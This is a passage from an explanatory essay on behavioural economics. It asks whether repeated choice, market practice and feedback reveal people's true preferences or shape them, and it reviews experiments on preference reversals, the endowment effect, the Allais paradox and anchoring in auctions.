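Alice eventually tries every food she expects to like, because even one she ranks low will some day be the only thing available. So in the long run she knows her true taste for all of those foods and has never tried the rest. Her beliefs then stop changing, and she chooses according to a single ranking, which may be wrong.

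Here is an example with three vegetables:

| | True value | Belief at the start | Belief in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potatoes | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Carrots | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Celeriac | 8 | −2 | −2 |

Alice's true ranking is potatoes, celeriac, carrots, but she settles on potatoes, carrots, celeriac. When potatoes are available she eats them, so her mistake makes no difference. When there are only carrots and celeriac, she eats carrots worth 6 instead of celeriac worth 8, and she loses 2 every time this happens for the rest of her life. When there is only celeriac, she goes hungry and loses 8. If each vegetable is available at half of all meals, independently of the others, she averages 6.5 per meal when she could have averaged 7.75.

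The usual tests would not show whether Alice is mistaken in thinking she dislikes celeriac. She gives the same answer every time. She chooses carrots over celeriac and would also pay more for them, so she shows no preference reversal, and Sarah Lichtenstein couldn't run a money pump on her. Ferreira and Gravel's tests wouldn't help either, because Alice would always refuse celeriac whether she really disliked it or was mistaken. Someone would have to get her to eat some to find out.

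The longer she lives, the more her remaining mistakes also tend to be underestimates. Suppose she thinks parsnips are worth 9 when they are really worth −3. She eats them once, finds out, and never eats them again. An observer might think her tastes were unstable, although she is only learning. But if she underrates a food badly enough, she doesn't eat it, so she never discovers her mistake. Delaney and colleagues connect this pessimism with a 2016 study by Levitt, which they cite as evidence that people are too cautious about large changes in their lives.

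### Life's too short

An obvious objection is that Alice treats her guess about celeriac as knowledge, whereas most people know what they haven't tried and sometimes try it to find out whether they like it. In *Preference discovery and experimentation*, Cooke (2017) studies the trade-off they face between enjoyment now and information for later. Delaney and colleagues give Alice the same foresight in their 2018 version, but she still doesn't discover some of her tastes.

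Suppose that Alice thinks celeriac is equally likely to be worth 8 or −12 to her, which averages out at −2. The cheapest time to try it is when there is nothing else to eat, since the experiment then costs her only 2 on average. If she likes it, she gains an average of 1.25 at every later meal, which is the difference between 7.75 and 6.5. If she hates it, she need never eat it again. Trying it is therefore worthwhile when

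*c* < *n* × *p* × *g*

where *c* is the cost of trying, *n* is the number of meals still to come, *p* is the chance that she will like it, and *g* is her average gain per meal if she does. With *c* = 2, *p* = 0.5 and *g* = 1.25, she needs only four more meals to justify the experiment.

But the answer changes quickly with the numbers. If shops have celeriac for only one meal in fifty, *g* falls to 0.05 and she needs more than 80 meals. If she thinks celeriac is worth either −4 or 0, the average is still −2, but trying it can't make her better off, so she never will, however long she lives. Her refusal might be rational even if she is wrong about how much she would like celeriac.

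The argument depends on people needing to try some minimum amount of a thing to learn whether they like it. If Alice could learn this from a crumb, she would lose almost nothing by trying a new food, and she would try them all. Delaney and colleagues reply that nobody can learn whether they like apples from a single atom of one. This seems right about apples and much more so about jobs, since a shop can offer free samples of soup, but a person may have to spend a year in a career to learn whether it suits them.

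Alice may also learn about one food from another. If she likes celery and thinks celeriac must be similar, she may raise her estimate of celeriac and try it. But such comparisons can also mislead her. In the 2017 paper, Delaney and colleagues imagine her disliking plantains and giving up on bananas, without realising that bananas are much sweeter. Forgetting makes things worse, because her beliefs drift back towards her first guesses between helpings, especially for foods she rarely eats.

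### Ten fruits and some bread

The imaginary-fruit experiment put real people in roughly Alice's position. Delaney and colleagues signed up 1,252 people online in February 2018, and about half of them finished. Most of the others never made a choice, probably because the server failed. The goods were bread and ten fruits with invented names. Bread was always on sale, and players knew it was worth 65 points. Each fruit was worth between 50 and 80 points, and the starting guess of its value could be wrong by up to 25 points in some games and up to 49 in others. One unit of a fruit revealed its exact value. All goods cost the same, and the points were converted into money at the end.

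Bread took the place of Alice's option to eat nothing. If the starting guess for a fruit's value was below 65, a player had no immediate reason to buy it, even if its true value was 80.

Delaney and colleagues counted how many players in the 10-round and 20-round games learned the value of every fruit that was better than bread, since missing one could cost a player money. They also counted candidates for lasting loss, meaning players who had tried every fruit they had reason to try but had still missed at least one that was better than bread. This number depends on how "reason" is defined. Under the narrow definition, a player has reason to try a fruit only if the starting guess is above 65. Under the broad definition, she also has reason to try a less promising fruit if what she learns might pay off later.

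| | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tried every good | 15.9% | 50.2% |
| Learned every good better than bread | 25.9% | 57.9% |
| Candidates for lasting loss, narrow definition | 35.5% | 32.8% |
| Candidates for lasting loss, broad definition | 12.7% | 12.4% |

Doubling the game from 10 to 20 rounds more than doubled the share of players who learned everything worth knowing, but hardly changed the share who were stuck. Delaney and colleagues think most players were closer to the narrow definition, which would make the higher figures more realistic. Players' choices in the first round give some support for this. People who plan ahead should explore more at the start of a long game, because they have longer to use what they learn, but players with 20 rounds tried fewer of the available goods in the first round than players with 10. Delaney and colleagues have no explanation for the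 difference.

In the longer game, 85.6% of players tried nothing new in the last three rounds. This is weaker evidence that they had settled down than it seems, because half of the players had tried everything by the end, so many of them had nothing new left to try. The rest knew the game was about to finish, so even curious players had little reason to explore. The counts of stuck players are better evidence because they allow for what each player still had reason to try.

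As expected, players became pessimistic. Their guesses were about right on average at the start, but by round 20 they undervalued the fruits they had never tried by an average of 15.34 points, nearly a quarter of the value of bread.

Players' choices were also messier than Alice's. In 21% of choices, they bought a fruit they had tried even though they knew another one on sale was worth more, usually by fewer than 10 points. After round five, the estimated rate at which players contradicted their own earlier choices fell by only about 0.6 percentage points per round, and their choices did not become perfectly consistent within 20 rounds. Some of those contradictions came from learning, since a player who discovers a better fruit should stop buying the old one.

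Players in the longer game earned 95.4% of the possible points in their last round. The loss of under 5% seems small, and part of it must come from careless choices between known fruits, but the experimenters also limited how much anyone could lose. A player who bought only bread would still have earned at least 65 points for every 80 available, or 81%, which is a better fallback than most people have when choosing a career.

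The experimenters fixed the tastes in the game, so it shows how learning can stall when tastes don't change. People's taste for real celeriac might not be fixed. Delaney and colleagues suggest that parents who coax children into trying the same food several times help them discover their tastes, but the coaxing may also give children tastes they would otherwise never have had. If Alice comes to enjoy celeriac after her tenth helping, that doesn't necessarily mean she was wrong to refuse the first.

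### Houses, spouses and insurance

Players mostly missed the fruits that Delaney and colleagues expected them to miss. They were more likely to miss a fruit if it was seldom on sale, if the starting guess of its value was low, or if the other goods were attractive. On average, a player was about 11 percentage points more likely to have tried a fruit that was on sale half the time than one on sale a quarter of the time. Players with a budget of six units per round were 6.5 percentage points more likely to have tried a given fruit than players with three. Less reliable guesses made players more willing to try unpromising fruits, as Alice is when she thinks celeriac might be worth 8, but less willing to try some of the promising ones.

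The same reasoning suggests that, outside the game, people know their tastes in coffee fairly well but their tastes in houses rather badly. Houses are expensive, buyers can't sample a small piece of one, and few people buy more than a handful. Delaney and colleagues put spouses in the same category, along with life insurance, which is especially hard to learn about because nobody claims on it more than once. People may also fail to find out whether they like something that looks unpleasant from a distance, even if it is cheap and common, like celeriac.

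They also expect people to have trouble learning their attitudes to risk. If Alice follows expected utility theory, she has nothing extra to learn, because once she knows what one orange and two oranges are worth to her, she can work out the value of an even chance of either. But if she also gives probabilities a weight of her own, as Tversky and Kahneman thought people do, she can learn that weight only from gambles, however many oranges she eats. Many of the best-known anomalies involve bets, so a defender of discovered preferences can argue that psychologists have been testing people on some of the tastes they are least likely to have learned. This is reasonable, but the defender also has to concede that people may never learn those tastes.

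In other cases, even trying the thing doesn't help much. Delaney and colleagues give the examples of charitable donations and the value of the environment, where a person may be unable to judge what she got even after paying for it. Alice can find out whether she likes celeriac from one mouthful, but a donor may give to the same charity every year for thirty years without seeing what her money did. By then, her giving will look as settled as Alice's taste for potatoes.

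## Which inconsistencies shrink with practice and feedback?

The gap between the most people will pay for an item and the least they will accept to sell it is the inconsistency that most often shrinks with practice. It has narrowed in most of the repeated auctions economists have run to study it.

Experienced traders show little reluctance to trade away what they have been given. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), the economist John List gave people at sports card shows one of two collectibles and offered to swap it for the other. He assigned the collectibles at random, so about half of the people should have wanted to swap. Ordinary collectors mostly kept what he gave them, while experienced dealers swapped much more readily.

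Experienced dealers are less reluctant to swap goods, perhaps because trading changes people or because people who hate parting with things don't last long as dealers. List tested for the second possibility and found that experience itself played a significant role. In 2011 he assigned trading experience at random, and it again reduced people's reluctance to swap.

It is less clear what the traders had learned. Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard studied this in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"* (2010). Someone with a mug may refuse to swap it for a pen because she isn't sure which she likes better, or because she is wary of trading and suspects a catch. Engelmann and Hollard thought the wariness mattered more. They required some people to trade in a series of exchanges and let others choose whether to trade. In a later test, the people who had been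 required to trade no longer tended to keep whatever they had been given.

This resembles the trap that kept Alice away from celeriac. Someone who is wary of trading avoids it, so she never finds out that it is harmless, and nobody in an ordinary market forces her to trade. If someone did, she would learn something about trading, but she might not learn any more about how much she likes mugs.

Professionals still show some anomalies, too. Loomes and colleagues mention another of List's studies, from 2002, which found a "more is less" effect among sportscard dealers. The dealers valued a set of good cards less when it came with a few poorer ones as extras.

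### Children at a card show

If trading makes people more consistent in general, and not just better at trading, it should affect their choices about other things. In *The Market*, List and Millimet (2004) tested this on children. In November 2000 they recruited 277 young people, mostly between 6 and 17, in and around sportscard shows at an American shopping mall. Each child got 11 sheets, each with a different set of combinations of juice boxes and bags of chips, and picked a favourite on every sheet. At the end the experimenter chose one sheet and handed over the combination the child had picked on it.

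List and Millimet counted how often the children's choices contradicted each other. Suppose a child takes three juices and three bags of chips on one sheet, when she could have had five juices and two bags. On another sheet she takes four juices and two bags, when she could have had three of each. Her first choice implies that she prefers three of each to five juices and two bags, which must be at least as good as four juices and two bags because it has one more juice. Her second choice contradicts that ranking. Economists call this a violation of the generalized axiom of revealed preference. If a child's choices contain no violations, a single ranking could explain them all.

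The children who already traded sportscards averaged fewer than two violations, and fewer than 30% of them had any. The rest, who were visiting the mall, averaged about 4.5, and nearly 70% had at least one. But the card traders may have been more careful to begin with. To test this, List and Millimet gave some of the 219 other children about $25 worth of sportscards and memorabilia and told them that dealers at the show would be interested. Whether a child got the gift depended on the hour she arrived. The following June, List and Millimet repeated the test with packs of gum and candy bars.

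Nearly all the returning children who received the gift had sold or swapped some of it. On average they had 1.93 fewer violations than in November, while the children who had neither received the gift nor taken up trading had 0.09 more. If trading had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. List and Millimet estimate that trading removes about 2.3 violations when they include everyone, but only about 1.3 when they exclude children who were trading before the study. They therefore attribute roughly half of the traders' advantage to the kind of child who takes up trading.

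These results depend on leaving out the ten children who didn't behave as their group was meant to. Two of the 42 who came back from the gift group never traded, and eight of the 31 from the other group started trading anyway. List and Millimet (2005), in *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality*, include them. In June, 22 of the 42 had no violations (52%), compared with 12 of the 31 (39%). The gift had raised the share of children who traded by only 69 percentage points, so List and Millimet divide the 13.7-point difference by 0.694 and estimate that trading makes a child 19.7 percentage points more likely to be fully consistent. The standard error is 16.8 points, so the true effect could easily be zero.

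List and Millimet also calculated how much the ten children could have distorted the result. At one extreme, if every child traded, the share who became more consistent between the two tests would rise by 6.4 points, and at the other extreme by 36.9. They call this robust evidence because even the lower figure is above zero. But the range accounts only for the ten children, not for chance variation in a sample of 73. When they accounted for that too, the lower figure could fall to −13. Only a third of the 219 children came back, and those with the gift came back more often (38% against 28%). The study makes it more likely than not that trading helps, but it isn't conclusive.

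The children who kept trading after they had got rid of their gifts improved the most, with 3.58 fewer violations, compared with 0.43 fewer among those who stopped. But the children weren't assigned to continue or stop, so selection may again explain the difference.

If trading cards does make a child's choices among sweets more consistent, she has probably learned the skill of comparing offers more carefully, since trading cards doesn't teach her which sweets she likes. The test, as List and Millimet designed it, also can't show that her tastes are lasting, because she could change her mind completely between November and June and still get a perfect score both times.

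### What people learn from watching a bet

Practice can also reduce a much older anomaly, the Allais paradox, which the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In one version, a person can have £30 for certain or an 80% chance of £40. She then faces a second choice, with both chances cut to a quarter of what they were: a 25% chance of £30 or a 20% chance of £40. Many people take the certain £30 the first time and try for the £40 the second time. Write *u*(30) for what £30 is worth to her, and count winning nothing as zero. According to expected utility theory, her two choices mean that

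*u*(30) > 0.8 × *u*(40)

0.25 × *u*(30) < 0.2 × *u*(40)

If she multiplies the second line by four, it becomes *u*(30) < 0.8 × *u*(40), which is the opposite of the first.

*Data Van de Kuilen & Wakker (2006)* lists every choice from an experiment in which 52 people faced 15 pairs of choices of this type. Half learned the results of their bets as they went along, and the other half could only think about their bets. A person contradicts herself if she takes the safer bet in one choice in a pair and the riskier bet in the other.

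| | First five pairs | Last five pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions, with feedback | 61 of 130 | 37 of 130 |
| Contradictions, without feedback | 82 of 130 | 87 of 130 |
| People with no contradictions, with feedback | 6 of 26 | 12 of 26 |
| People with no contradictions, without feedback | 0 of 26 | 1 of 26 |

People became more consistent when they saw outcomes, but not when they could only think. This fits poorly with Plott's expectation that people learn by reflection as well as by experience. Practice without feedback did make people's answers more repeatable. Two people gave the same contradictory answers every time in the first five pairs, and seven did in the last five.

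There are two reasons for caution. First, the group with feedback was already more consistent in the first pair, when feedback had hardly had time to work, with 12 contradictions against 18 in the other group. Second, both kinds of contradiction fell with feedback, the kind Allais described from 37 to 26 and the opposite kind from 24 to 11. If people were only choosing at random some of the time, the two kinds should be about equally common, so the excess of one over the other roughly measures the systematic part. That excess went from 13 to 15. In these data, feedback seems to have made people steadier, but it didn't remove the bias.

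Van de Kuilen's later experiment, published in 2009 as a direct test of Plott's hypothesis, gives a more favourable result. He measured how much weight 62 people gave to different probabilities. In expected utility theory, a 0.19 chance of a prize counts for exactly 0.19 of the prize's worth, so a graph of the weights against the probabilities is a straight line. Most people's graphs are curved, because they give small chances too much weight and large chances too little. Someone who treats a 0.19 chance as 0.3, for example, will overprice a long shot. The graphs moved significantly towards a straight line when people saw the outcome after each choice, but not when people made the same repeated choices without seeing the outcomes.

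Plott predicted this, but it is odd that outcomes matter so much, because the experimenter has already told people the chances. Losing a bet with an 80% chance of winning teaches someone nothing new about the bet and makes taking it no more of a mistake. She may have learned how losing feels, which would be value learning. Or she may have started to treat the bets as a series. An 80% chance of £40 pays £32 on average, so anyone who takes it repeatedly will probably end up with more than someone who always takes a sure £30. Someone who follows the rule "take whichever pays more on average" will weight probabilities linearly and never contradict herself, whatever her taste for risk in a single choice.

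The individual choices that Van de Kuilen and Wakker list give some support to the second explanation. Six people in the feedback group contradicted themselves in the first five pairs but not in the last five. Five of the six ended up taking the riskier bet every time, as someone following the rule would do if the riskier bets paid more on average, which they usually do in such experiments. But these five could have discovered that they didn't mind risk. And the rule can't explain everyone's choices, because the share of safe choices across the whole group fell only from 43% to 37%.

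What people learn from outcomes also depends on which outcomes they happen to see. Harman et al. (2015) studied people who learned about Allais-type gambles by playing them, and found that the same person could give a rare outcome too much weight or too little, depending on when it came up, how large it was and how well the gambles had paid so far. Practice sometimes makes people take more risks, but Loomes and colleagues cite three experiments in which people became more cautious over a long series of choices between bets. If people were uncovering a fixed attitude to risk, the kind of practice shouldn't determine whether they became more or less cautious.

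A good test would be to let people practise until their choices were consistent, then offer them one large bet that they knew would not be repeated. If they had only learned a rule for a series of bets, many should go back to choosing the certain money.

### Money pumps

Preference reversals disappear fastest when they immediately cost people money. In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu took people whose choices between bets contradicted the prices they put on them, and ran them through a money pump like the one Lichtenstein used on her student, except that the trades were compulsory. People soon stopped giving answers that cost them money, and they kept avoiding reversals when Chu and Chu gave them new bets.

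Loomes and colleagues describe two later studies. In 2003, Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren found that the lesson carried over to imaginary choices, where nobody could lose anything, and even to gambles on outdoor experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. In 2007, Cherry and Shogren found that a hypothetical explanation of money pumps had a similar effect, without anyone losing real money.

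A person can remove a preference reversal by lowering her price for the long shot or by choosing it over the safer bet. In these experiments people mainly lowered the price, which fits the idea that they genuinely preferred the safer bet and had been overpricing the long shot. But Cherry and Shogren also found that people tended to lower their prices for other unlikely wins, in settings where there was no second bet and so no contradiction to remove. That looks more like a general lesson, such as "don't ask so much for long shots". People could learn this, and it may well be a good lesson, without finding out what any particular bet is worth to them.

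Loomes and colleagues doubt that the exploitation of inconsistent preferences matters much outside the laboratory. Professional traders do exploit inconsistent prices, but ordinary shoppers rarely meet anyone who takes their money this way, except in confidence tricks. Most people probably avoid those tricks by not answering the door to strangers, which doesn't require consistent preferences.

### Why the price should be in the middle

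In 1996, James Cox and David Grether had people sell bets in repeated auctions, a setting closer to an ordinary market and without a money pump. Over the rounds, preference reversals became less one-sided and, to a lesser extent, less common. This seemed to support the view that preferences are discovered.

The difficulty is that Cox and Grether used second-price auctions, in which the seller who asks the least sells at the second-lowest asking price. Everyone therefore sees a price lower than most people asked. If people drift towards prices they have seen, asking prices will fall from round to round even if nobody is correcting a mistake. They will probably fall furthest for the long shot, because many prices look reasonable for a bet with an £18 prize, while nobody will ask much more than £4 for a bet with a £4 prize. Preference reversals will then become rarer. Cox and Grether did find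 that people asked for more after seeing higher prices and less after seeing lower ones.

Drifting towards the published price can also close the gap between buying and selling prices artificially. When the second-highest bid sets the price, most buyers see a price above their own bid and raise their bids, while sellers drift downwards. In 2001 Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler ran auctions for coffee mugs in groups of ten people. In second-price auctions, bids rose and asking prices fell, as usual. In ninth-price auctions, where the published price comes from the other end of the range, bids fell and asking prices rose, so the gap grew even though people had just as much practice.

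This is why Loomes and colleagues used the median asking price as the market price. The person who asked for the median is already at the market price, and everyone else may drift towards it from above or below. If they move only part of the way, none of them crosses the median, so the price stays the same. Any change in the market price must therefore come from something other than drift.

The median also shows which mistakes traders have a reason to correct. For example, five sellers might have bets worth £1, £2, £3, £4 and £5 to them, and all ask for 90p too much.

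| True value | First asking price | Final asking price |
|---|---|---|
| £1 | £1.90 | £1.90 |
| £2 | £2.90 | £2.90 |
| £3 | £3.90 | £3.00 |
| £4 | £4.90 | £4.90 |
| £5 | £5.90 | £5.90 |

The price in the first round is £3.90. The two lowest sellers sell at that price, which is more than they asked for. The two highest sellers rightly keep their bets, which are worth more than £3.90 to them. Only the middle seller has reason for regret, because she would have gladly sold at £3.90. She lowers her asking price after each round in which she misses a sale she wants, until she reaches £3. The price is then the same as if all five sellers had asked for what their bets were worth to them, though the other four are still asking for 90p too much.

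In another part of their study, List and Millimet set up bargaining markets in which all the buyers were children who had made inconsistent choices. Prices still came close to what economic theory predicts after a few rounds, so such prices are poor evidence that traders choose consistently. The children's inexperience did hurt them, because the sellers ended up with most of the gains from trade.

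### Six rounds with two bets

Loomes and colleagues put their 175 students into 33 groups of five or seven. After some practice with vouchers worth a fixed sum, each group bought and sold the long shot, with its £18 prize, and the safer bet, with its £4 prize. The experimenters gave buyers £9 in cash and gave sellers the bet. Each auction ran for six rounds. To discourage bargaining, students answered questions on a computer about whether they would pay or accept £9, then £6, then £3, and so on, narrowing the answer down in steps of 50p, rather than naming a price. After each round the students learned the price and whether they had traded. After all the auctions, they chose between the two bets. The experimenters then picked one round or the final choice at random and carried it out for real.

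The gap between buying and selling valuations shrank with practice, much as the discovered preferences view predicts. The gap here is between the average valuations of people in the middle of the range, who set the market price.

| | Selling, round 1 | Selling, round 6 | Buying, round 1 | Buying, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | £5.40 | £3.83 | £3.75 | £3.64 |
| Safer bet | £3.34 | £3.02 | £2.96 | £2.87 |

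The gap in market prices fell from £1.65 to 20p for the long shot and from 38p to 15p for the safer bet, and neither remaining gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. The average gap among individuals fell from £1.46 to 53p for the long shot and from 60p to 40p for the safer bet, but both remained clearly above zero. Loomes and colleagues had predicted this pattern.

Almost all of the change came from sellers, who began by asking far too much for the long shot. We would expect this if the gap came largely from misplaced bargaining, which students could unlearn as they came to understand the auction. Sellers' dislike of giving things up may also have faded. Loomes and colleagues suggest that people who repeatedly plan to sell something may stop thinking of it as theirs to lose.

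However, the usual preference reversal, in which people choose the safer bet but price the long shot higher, remained much more common than the opposite kind.

| | Usual, round 1 | Opposite, round 1 | Usual, round 6 | Opposite, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using selling prices | 49 | 10 | 42 | 19 |
| Using buying prices | 39 | 10 | 41 | 12 |

When people gave selling prices, their reversals became less one-sided but no less common, with 59 in the first round and 61 in the last. When they gave buying prices, there was no improvement. If people had been correcting errors, reversals in either direction should have become less common.

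With practice, sellers lowered their price for the long shot relative to the safer bet. In selling auctions, the market price of the long shot fell from 1.62 times that of the safer bet in the first round to 1.27 times in the sixth. In buying auctions, the ratio was 1.27 in both rounds. Practice seems to have brought sellers' relative prices down to the buyers' level but reduced the inconsistency no further, even though buyers' own prices still conflicted with their choices.

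People whose prices were close to the market price had the most to lose from mistakes, so they should have been the most accurate by the end. Loomes and colleagues picked out the 58 students whose last asking prices for both bets were within 50p of the market price. Seventeen of them still showed the usual reversal and five showed the opposite one, about the same as everyone else. The number of groups that showed the usual reversal as a whole fell from 10 to 3 in selling auctions but rose from 5 to 8 in buying auctions, though these numbers are too small to test.

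The students chose between the bets only once, so the experiment did not test how practice would affect their choices. Loomes and colleagues argue that practice usually makes people's choices more cautious, as in three experiments they cite, so more of the students would have chosen the safer bet, producing more of the usual reversals. They also point out that the average market price of the long shot never fell below its average payout of £3.42, though most people would choose a bet's average payout for certain over the bet itself.

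A defender of the discovered view could more reasonably object that nobody played a bet until the session was over. The students learned a lot about auctions but didn't experience holding a long shot and losing. Van de Kuilen's experiment suggests that such experience could matter. The students' results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that markets alone reveal consistent preferences, but weaker evidence against Plott's whole hypothesis, which also allows people to learn from consequences.

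Braga, Humphrey and Starmer found that more exposure to a market first removed the usual preference reversal and then encouraged the opposite one. If people lower their price for the long shot because they notice it is too high, they should stop when it is right. Instead, the price seems to have kept falling until people who chose the long shot were pricing it below the safer bet. Something other than correcting errors must have been pushing it down. If the experiment had stopped halfway, when there were few reversals of either kind, it might have seemed that people had discovered their preferences.

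### When feedback works

| Anomaly | Kind of feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to swap | Market experience (List), exchanges people had to make (Engelmann and Hollard) | Much weaker or gone |
| Buying and selling gap | Repeated median-price auctions (Loomes and colleagues) | Gone from prices, smaller among individuals |
| Contradictory choices of snacks | Trading sportscards (List and Millimet) | Probably fewer |
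| Allais paradox | Outcomes of bets (Van de Kuilen and Wakker) | Fewer contradictions, but just as lopsided |
| Allais paradox | None, only time to think (Van de Kuilen and Wakker) | No improvement |
| Curved probability weights | Outcomes of bets (van de Kuilen) | Closer to a straight line |
| Preference reversal | Money pump (Chu and Chu) | Quickly reduced, including for new bets |
| Preference reversal | Repeated second-price auctions (Cox and Grether) | Less one-sided and somewhat rarer, perhaps through drift |
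| Preference reversal | Repeated median-price auctions (Loomes and colleagues) | As common as before |
| Preference reversal | Longer market exposure (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer) | Usual kind gone, then the opposite kind |

Inconsistencies shrank most clearly when people could see that a particular answer had hurt them, or that something they feared had done no harm, and the remedy was obvious. A seller who misses a sale can ask for less, and someone who loses money in a money pump can lower the price that allowed the loss. The students in the median-price auctions got no such feedback about their reversals. They priced the two bets in separate auctions and chose between them at the end, and no one ever lost money for giving a price that disagreed with a choice. The experiments in which people watched their bets play out are the hardest to fit into this pattern, because people can lose money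 on a bet without having made a mistake.

People could apply most of these remedies without knowing their own tastes. A student can stop bargaining because she understands the auction, or ask less for every long shot because asking high prices has worked out badly for her. Either way, her answers will become more consistent, even if she had no view beforehand about what the bet was worth to her.

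## Does practice uncover a preference or create one?

People's answers should become more consistent with practice whether they are discovering their preferences or making them up and then sticking to them. Suppose a student has no idea what a long-shot bet is worth to her. She says £4 because it sounds reasonable, remembers it, and repeats it the next time. When the experimenter shows her a slightly better bet, she asks for £4.50. After a few rounds she looks just like someone who started with a real ranking, because she has built one around her first guess.

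If practice uncovers a preference the student already had, she should reach the same price whether her first guess was £2 or £6. If practice creates the preference, her first guess may permanently affect her answers. The same student can't repeat the experiment without remembering the first time, so researchers randomly assign people to groups with different starting prices and check whether the groups' prices converge.

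Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, designed an auction experiment to distinguish the discovery of existing preferences from shaping, in which people's valuations drift towards prices they have seen. They suggest that shaping happens when people start with vague preferences and use prices as a guide.

### Both start at £2

In Tufano's formula for shaping, people close a fixed fraction *θ* of the distance between their last bid and the last price. Take two people who are alike in every way and both begin by bidding £2. One keeps seeing a price of £1 and the other keeps seeing £3. If *θ* is 0.3, the first person's next bid is £2 + 0.3 × (£1 − £2) = £1.70, and the second person's is £2.30. They continue like this:

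| Adjustments | Sees £1 | Sees £3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £2.00 | £2.00 |
| 1 | £1.70 | £2.30 |
| 2 | £1.49 | £2.51 |
| 3 | £1.34 | £2.66 |
| 4 | £1.24 | £2.76 |
| 5 | £1.17 | £2.83 |

Each adjustment leaves 70% of the remaining distance, so after five adjustments 0.7⁵, or about 17%, is left. Both people changed their bids by 30p at first and now change them by about 7p. Their bids are now £1.66 apart, and the only difference between the two people is the price they saw. Yet anyone who watched just one of them would probably conclude that she was gradually discovering what the thing was worth to her.

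### Drinking vinegar for money

Tufano tested for this with the mixture of vinegar and Lucozade. He randomly divided 200 students into 32 markets of five or seven people. After everyone had drunk a 30 ml sample, each student ticked whether they would drink another 60 ml if paid each of thirty amounts between 1p and £3. The experimenters ranked the answers in each market on a blackboard and took the middle one as the market price. Everyone who had asked for less drank the mixture on the spot and earned the market price. Each market ran six rounds.

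Unlike the students who traded bets, Tufano's students knew from experience what they were selling. It also had no price in the shops, they couldn't resell it, and they couldn't judge their own tolerance for vinegar from another student's.

In the first period, average bids did not differ significantly across the 32 markets. Differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in bids, about what chance would produce when 200 people are split into that many groups. By the sixth period, these differences accounted for 57% of the variation, and the averages clearly differed.

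| | Period 1 | Period 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between markets (sum of squares) | 26.3 | 78.3 |
| Variation within markets (sum of squares) | 127.8 | 59.9 |
| Share between markets | 17% | 57% |

The total variation fell by only about a tenth, but by the end the students disagreed mostly with people in other markets.

It is hard to explain why the markets moved apart if the students were uncovering preferences they already had, since random assignment should have spread any early mistakes evenly across the markets. It also isn't obvious why running more than six periods, as a defender of the discovered view could request, would bring the markets back together.

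Tufano also estimated *θ* and got 0.77, which would mean that students closed more than three-quarters of the gap between their bids and the price each time. This is probably too high. If a student's bids vary around her usual bid, a lower bid will tend to follow an unusually high one, and the estimate will count some of that fall as a move towards the price. The comparison between markets doesn't have this problem.

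The experiment can't show why the students' bids moved together. Students could see everyone's bids on the blackboard, so some may have wanted to fit in, and Tufano mentions conformism as a possible link. In that case the market may have changed what they reported more than what they wanted. Even then, we couldn't reliably learn a person's own valuation from her behaviour in a repeated market, because a student's final bid depended heavily on which room she had sat in.

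### Planting an expectation

The coffee-mug auctions that Knetsch, Tang and Thaler ran in 2001 also suggest that practice doesn't just uncover preferences. The rule for picking the price mattered more than it should have if practice had been revealing what a mug was worth to people.

Isoni and colleagues set the starting points themselves. In one part of their experiment, 204 students sold a bet that paid £50 with a 0.05 chance and £1 otherwise, so its average payout was £3.45. Before the first auction, they had to predict the price in another group by picking a range from a list. For half of them the list began with "£20 or more", and for the other half it began with £1 to £2. Both lists covered every possible price, so neither gave the students any information about the bet.

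The lists influenced the students' price predictions, which averaged £12.11 among those who saw the high list and £6.72 among the others. The groups' own asking prices also differed. The groups then traded separately for eight rounds.

| Average market price | Round 1 | Round 7 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High list | £10.19 | £6.06 | £6.33 |
| Low list | £6.90 | £4.61 | £4.38 |
| Difference | £3.29 | £1.45 | £1.95 |

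Practice brought both prices down towards the average payout and removed roughly half of the difference between them. But when Isoni and colleagues fitted a curve to the prices, it levelled off at £6.35 for one set of groups and £4.75 for the other. The last round may overstate the difference, because the students had just seen the lists again and made another prediction, but the difference was also statistically significant in round 7.

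In the other part of the experiment, Isoni and colleagues tried to separate copying from the correction of costly mistakes by studying markets where mistakes cost nothing. They gave some students a poor bet, which paid £9 with a 0.2 chance and £2 otherwise, and put them in markets with students who owned much better bets. They chose the mix of bets so that the price would always fall between £7 and £9. Nearly all the owners of the poor bet sold it in nearly every round, for about twice its average payout, so they had no reason to regret the price they had asked for.

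They raised their asking prices anyway, from an average of £4.64 in the first round to £5.67 in the eighth. Students who traded the same bet only among themselves lowered theirs, from £4.25 to £3.83. Owners of the good bets, for whom the price was always disappointingly low, lowered their asking prices, though by less.

Isoni and colleagues then regrouped the students so that everyone in a market owned the same bet and mistakes could cost them money again. Over eight rounds the price of the poor bet fell from £5.53 to £4.42, but it ended at £3.68 in the groups that had never seen the high prices. The good bet also ended too low, at £10.33 instead of £10.93. These differences in final price only just pass a one-sided test and would fail a two-sided one, so the evidence that shaping persists after correction is weaker than the evidence that it happens.

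One result supports the view that preferences are discovered. When the owners of the poor bet joined their new groups, they lowered their average asking price from £5.67 to £5.35 before seeing any prices there. They would have had no reason to do this if their only idea of the bet's worth came from the prices they had already seen. Isoni and colleagues conclude that people probably have underlying preferences of some kind, and that treating preferences as completely malleable is too extreme.

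They also consider an explanation in which people's preferences are stable but depend on the prices they expect. Many people hate a bad deal. Someone who expects a bet to sell for £8 may refuse £5 for it, even though she would have accepted £5 if she had expected £4. If people dislike bad deals more than they enjoy good ones, this would explain why high prices raised students' asking prices more than low prices lowered them. Under this explanation, the student's behaviour is reasonable, but she has no value for the bet itself that a market could reveal.

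Some studies find little or no shaping. John List and Jason Shogren studied auctions for sandwiches that carried different risks of food poisoning. According to Loomes and colleagues, List and Shogren found only a small effect of past prices, and none when people had fuller information about the sandwiches. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer found little sign that bids moved towards past prices, but strong evidence that people bid less after a bad result in the market. This counts against copying as a general explanation, but it gives little support to discovery either, because bids kept falling after people had become consistent.

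### Social security numbers

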